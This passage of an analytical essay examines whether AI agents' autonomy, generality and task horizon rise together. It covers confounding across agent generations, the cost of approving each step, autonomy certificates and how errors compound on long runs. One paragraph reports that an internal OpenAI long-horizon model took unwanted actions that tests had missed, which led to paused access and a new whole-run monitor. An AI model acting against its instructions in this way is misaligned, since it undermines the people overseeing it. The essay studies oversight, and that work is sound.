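| All eight | | 0.8 |

Among the older agents, those with autonomy 2 are no more general than those with autonomy 1, and the newer agents show the same pattern. But every newer agent scores higher than every older one on both autonomy and generality. Each score has a variance of 1.25 across the eight agents, of which 1 comes from the gap between generations and 0.25 from differences within them. Only the gap makes the two scores rise together, so their correlation is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. Kendall's tau is lower, at 16 / 28, or about 0.57. If the newer agents scored only one level higher on each dimension instead of two, the correlation would still be 0.5.

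The pooled figure is correct and would help someone guess an agent's generality from its autonomy without knowing the agent's age, but it would be useless to a regulator comparing the agents released this year.

The 2025 AI Agent Index is partly protected from this problem because most of its products are recent and it describes them all as of the same date. Two of them could still run on models released a year apart. Pooling the 2025 edition with the earlier catalogue by Casper and colleagues would be riskier.

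Comparing only agents of the same age removes the distortion, but also most of the effect of better models. Even if the correlation between two dimensions disappears among agents from the same year, better models may still have raised both from one year to the next.

### The cost of approving every step

Long tasks could also raise autonomy directly, because approving each step takes a person's time. If reading and approving an action takes 15 seconds, the user spends two and a half minutes on a job of 10 actions and 100 minutes on a job of 400, which leaves little reason to delegate the longer job.

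Users who don't want to approve every step of a long job can stop approving each step or keep jobs short. Anthropic gives the first response as one explanation for why human involvement is lower on the most complex tasks (67% of tool calls) than on the simplest (87%). The builders whom Pan and colleagues interviewed often kept jobs short by capping the number of steps. Both responses make long jobs with approval at every step rare. If agents were otherwise spread evenly across the four combinations of long or short jobs and close or loose supervision, removing that combination would raise the correlation between autonomy and horizon from 0 to 0.5.

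This link doesn't involve generality. Approving 400 invoice matches is as tedious as approving 400 steps of varied office work.

Anthropic couldn't test its alternative explanation, that experienced users bring more of the complex tasks. It can track users' experience in Claude Code, but some of the rise in automatic approval there may come from users changing a default setting that never suited them.

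People who stop approving individual steps may still be watching. Anthropic estimates that 73% of the tool calls it sampled had a person involved in some way, though its classifier tends to overstate this, and that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. Long tasks probably raise autonomy if it means the absence of approvals, but the effect is likely to be smaller if it means that nobody is able to step in.

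### Autonomy as a decision

Feng and colleagues concede that capability can influence autonomy, but they argue that developers can set the two separately. Their reasons for choosing a level mostly concern the stakes and the user. L1 suits high-stakes expert work and people who want to learn a skill instead of having the agent do the job. L4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions. L5 may be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's mistakes can't affect anything outside. Any of these reasons could apply to a narrow agent or a broad one.

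They also propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent may operate in a particular environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to reapply. An agent that gained tools would therefore not automatically keep its permitted level of autonomy or move to a higher one.

By this argument, developers can separate autonomy from capability, but they may not usually do so. If most companies chose to give better models more freedom, the two would still rise together. There is some separation in existing products. Feng and colleagues classify OpenAI's earlier web agent, Operator, as L2, while Staufer and colleagues put Comet at L4 to L5, although both can work on ordinary web pages.

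Anthropic concluded that people allow models less autonomy than the models can handle. This is weaker evidence than it seems that capability and autonomy diverge, because agents would rank the same on both if users held every agent back in the same proportion. Suppose three agents could work alone for 1, 2 and 4 hours, and their users allow 10, 20 and 40 minutes. The agents rank in the same order on both measures. The rankings can differ only if the gap varies between products, for example because one company is more cautious than another, and Anthropic's comparison covers a single product.

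OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company deliberately restricted a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company, but paused access after the model took unwanted actions that tests before deployment had not caught. It wrote new tests based on those failures and trained the model to keep to its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run, whereas earlier controls had looked at one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. OpenAI tried the new safeguards on a small set of the earlier tasks and then restored limited access.

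The model could pursue long plans throughout, but OpenAI withdrew all the autonomy it had allowed the model, then restored some in a form that resembles L4, with the user stepping in when the monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI restricted the model because of its long horizon, arguing that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A longer horizon can therefore lead a company to allow less autonomy. But OpenAI did not make users approve every step when it restored access, which fits the argument that such approval is impractical on long runs. This is one company's account of one internal model, so it can't show how often companies respond this way.

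### Errors over a long run

Long unsupervised runs also give errors more chances to occur. Suppose a job has N steps, all of them must be right, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

P(success) = p^N

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

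An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time looks reliable on short jobs but fails most 100-step jobs. If a test catches nine in ten errors and the agent repairs them, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the agent completes about 90% of 100-step jobs.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat the formula only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error can make the next more likely. In their simple model of recovery, at each step a run without an error has a 3% chance of making one, and a run with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never recovers, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance per step of repairing the error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which covers three domains, likewise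 concludes that catching the first error matters more than making fewer errors.

This favours long unsupervised runs in work that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests or matching invoices to payments. Such work is often narrow. A broad agent needs a different check for each kind of work, and some kinds are hard to check. Anthropic makes a similar point about trust, noting that people can run software to see if it works, whereas checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. If so, autonomy and horizon would rise together in narrow, checkable work, while generality would tend to fall.

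Agents don't reliably use the evidence they have. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. However, a sample of only failed runs would exclude most runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take people up to five minutes to 52% on tasks that take two hours or more. The drop depended heavily on the kind of work. On a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, software work fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while structured document work barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with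 15 to 25 for software tasks that take people equally long. The number of steps seems to matter more than the time a person would need, as the formula implies.

Software is also the easiest of these fields to check, yet its scores fell the most. Easy checking helps people find failures afterwards, which may be why they let coding agents run for a long time, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent gets the job right.

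Khanal and colleagues argue that reliability falls faster than the formula predicts, but eight of their ten models did better than predicted on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes. One that did worse was Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 76% of the shortest tasks. Khanal and colleagues treat the 30-to-120-minute tasks as four times as long, so they predict a success rate of 0.76⁴, or about 33%, but they observed 22%. The three strongest models still completed about 80% of the tasks that take people two hours or more.

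The results in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also fit the formula poorly. If an agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time, the formula gives it an 80% chance of finishing 22 steps and a 50% chance of finishing 69, so its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR found roughly a fifth. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the time a human needs for the task, success declines more gradually than it would if errors were independent and every step equally hard. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists how errors compound over long runs as an open research question. The formula is a reasonable argument for caution about long runs, but a poor way to predict how a particular product will do.

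### Which explanations can the evidence tell apart?

The explanations predict different signs for the three correlations.

| Explanation | Autonomy and horizon | Generality and horizon | Autonomy and generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better models | Positive, if makers allow better models more freedom | Positive | Positive, on the same condition |
| Old and new agents in one list | Positive, if newer agents score higher on both | Positive, on the same condition | Positive, on the same condition |
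| Approval is impractical on long jobs | Positive | No effect | No effect |
| Developers set autonomy separately | Weaker | No effect | Weaker |
| Errors compound | Negative where checking is hard | Negative | Negative |

The usage records mostly cover autonomy and horizon, which several explanations predict will rise together. In Claude Code, runs were longer when Claude made more of the decisions. This could be because models improved, because users tired of approving steps, or because the data mix older and newer sessions. The pattern is evidence that compounding errors don't keep all long runs under close supervision, but it can't show which of the other causes produced it.

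The correlation between autonomy and generality would better distinguish the explanations, because better models raise it and compounding errors lower it. Across product types in the 2025 AI Agent Index, the relationship has no consistent direction. Either both effects are weak in that sample or they roughly cancel out, and nobody can tell which without a score for breadth.

The evidence suggests that an agent's autonomy does not depend only on its model's ability. Products built on the same model families span all five levels of autonomy, and Claude Code showed more autonomy than Anthropic's chat and office products even when all used Sonnet models.

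Compounding errors and builders' caution are much harder to separate. Builders told Pan and colleagues that they cap steps partly to keep agents reliable, so their caution may be a response to compounding errors. Either could explain the short production runs that Pan and colleagues found, and so could customers having short jobs.
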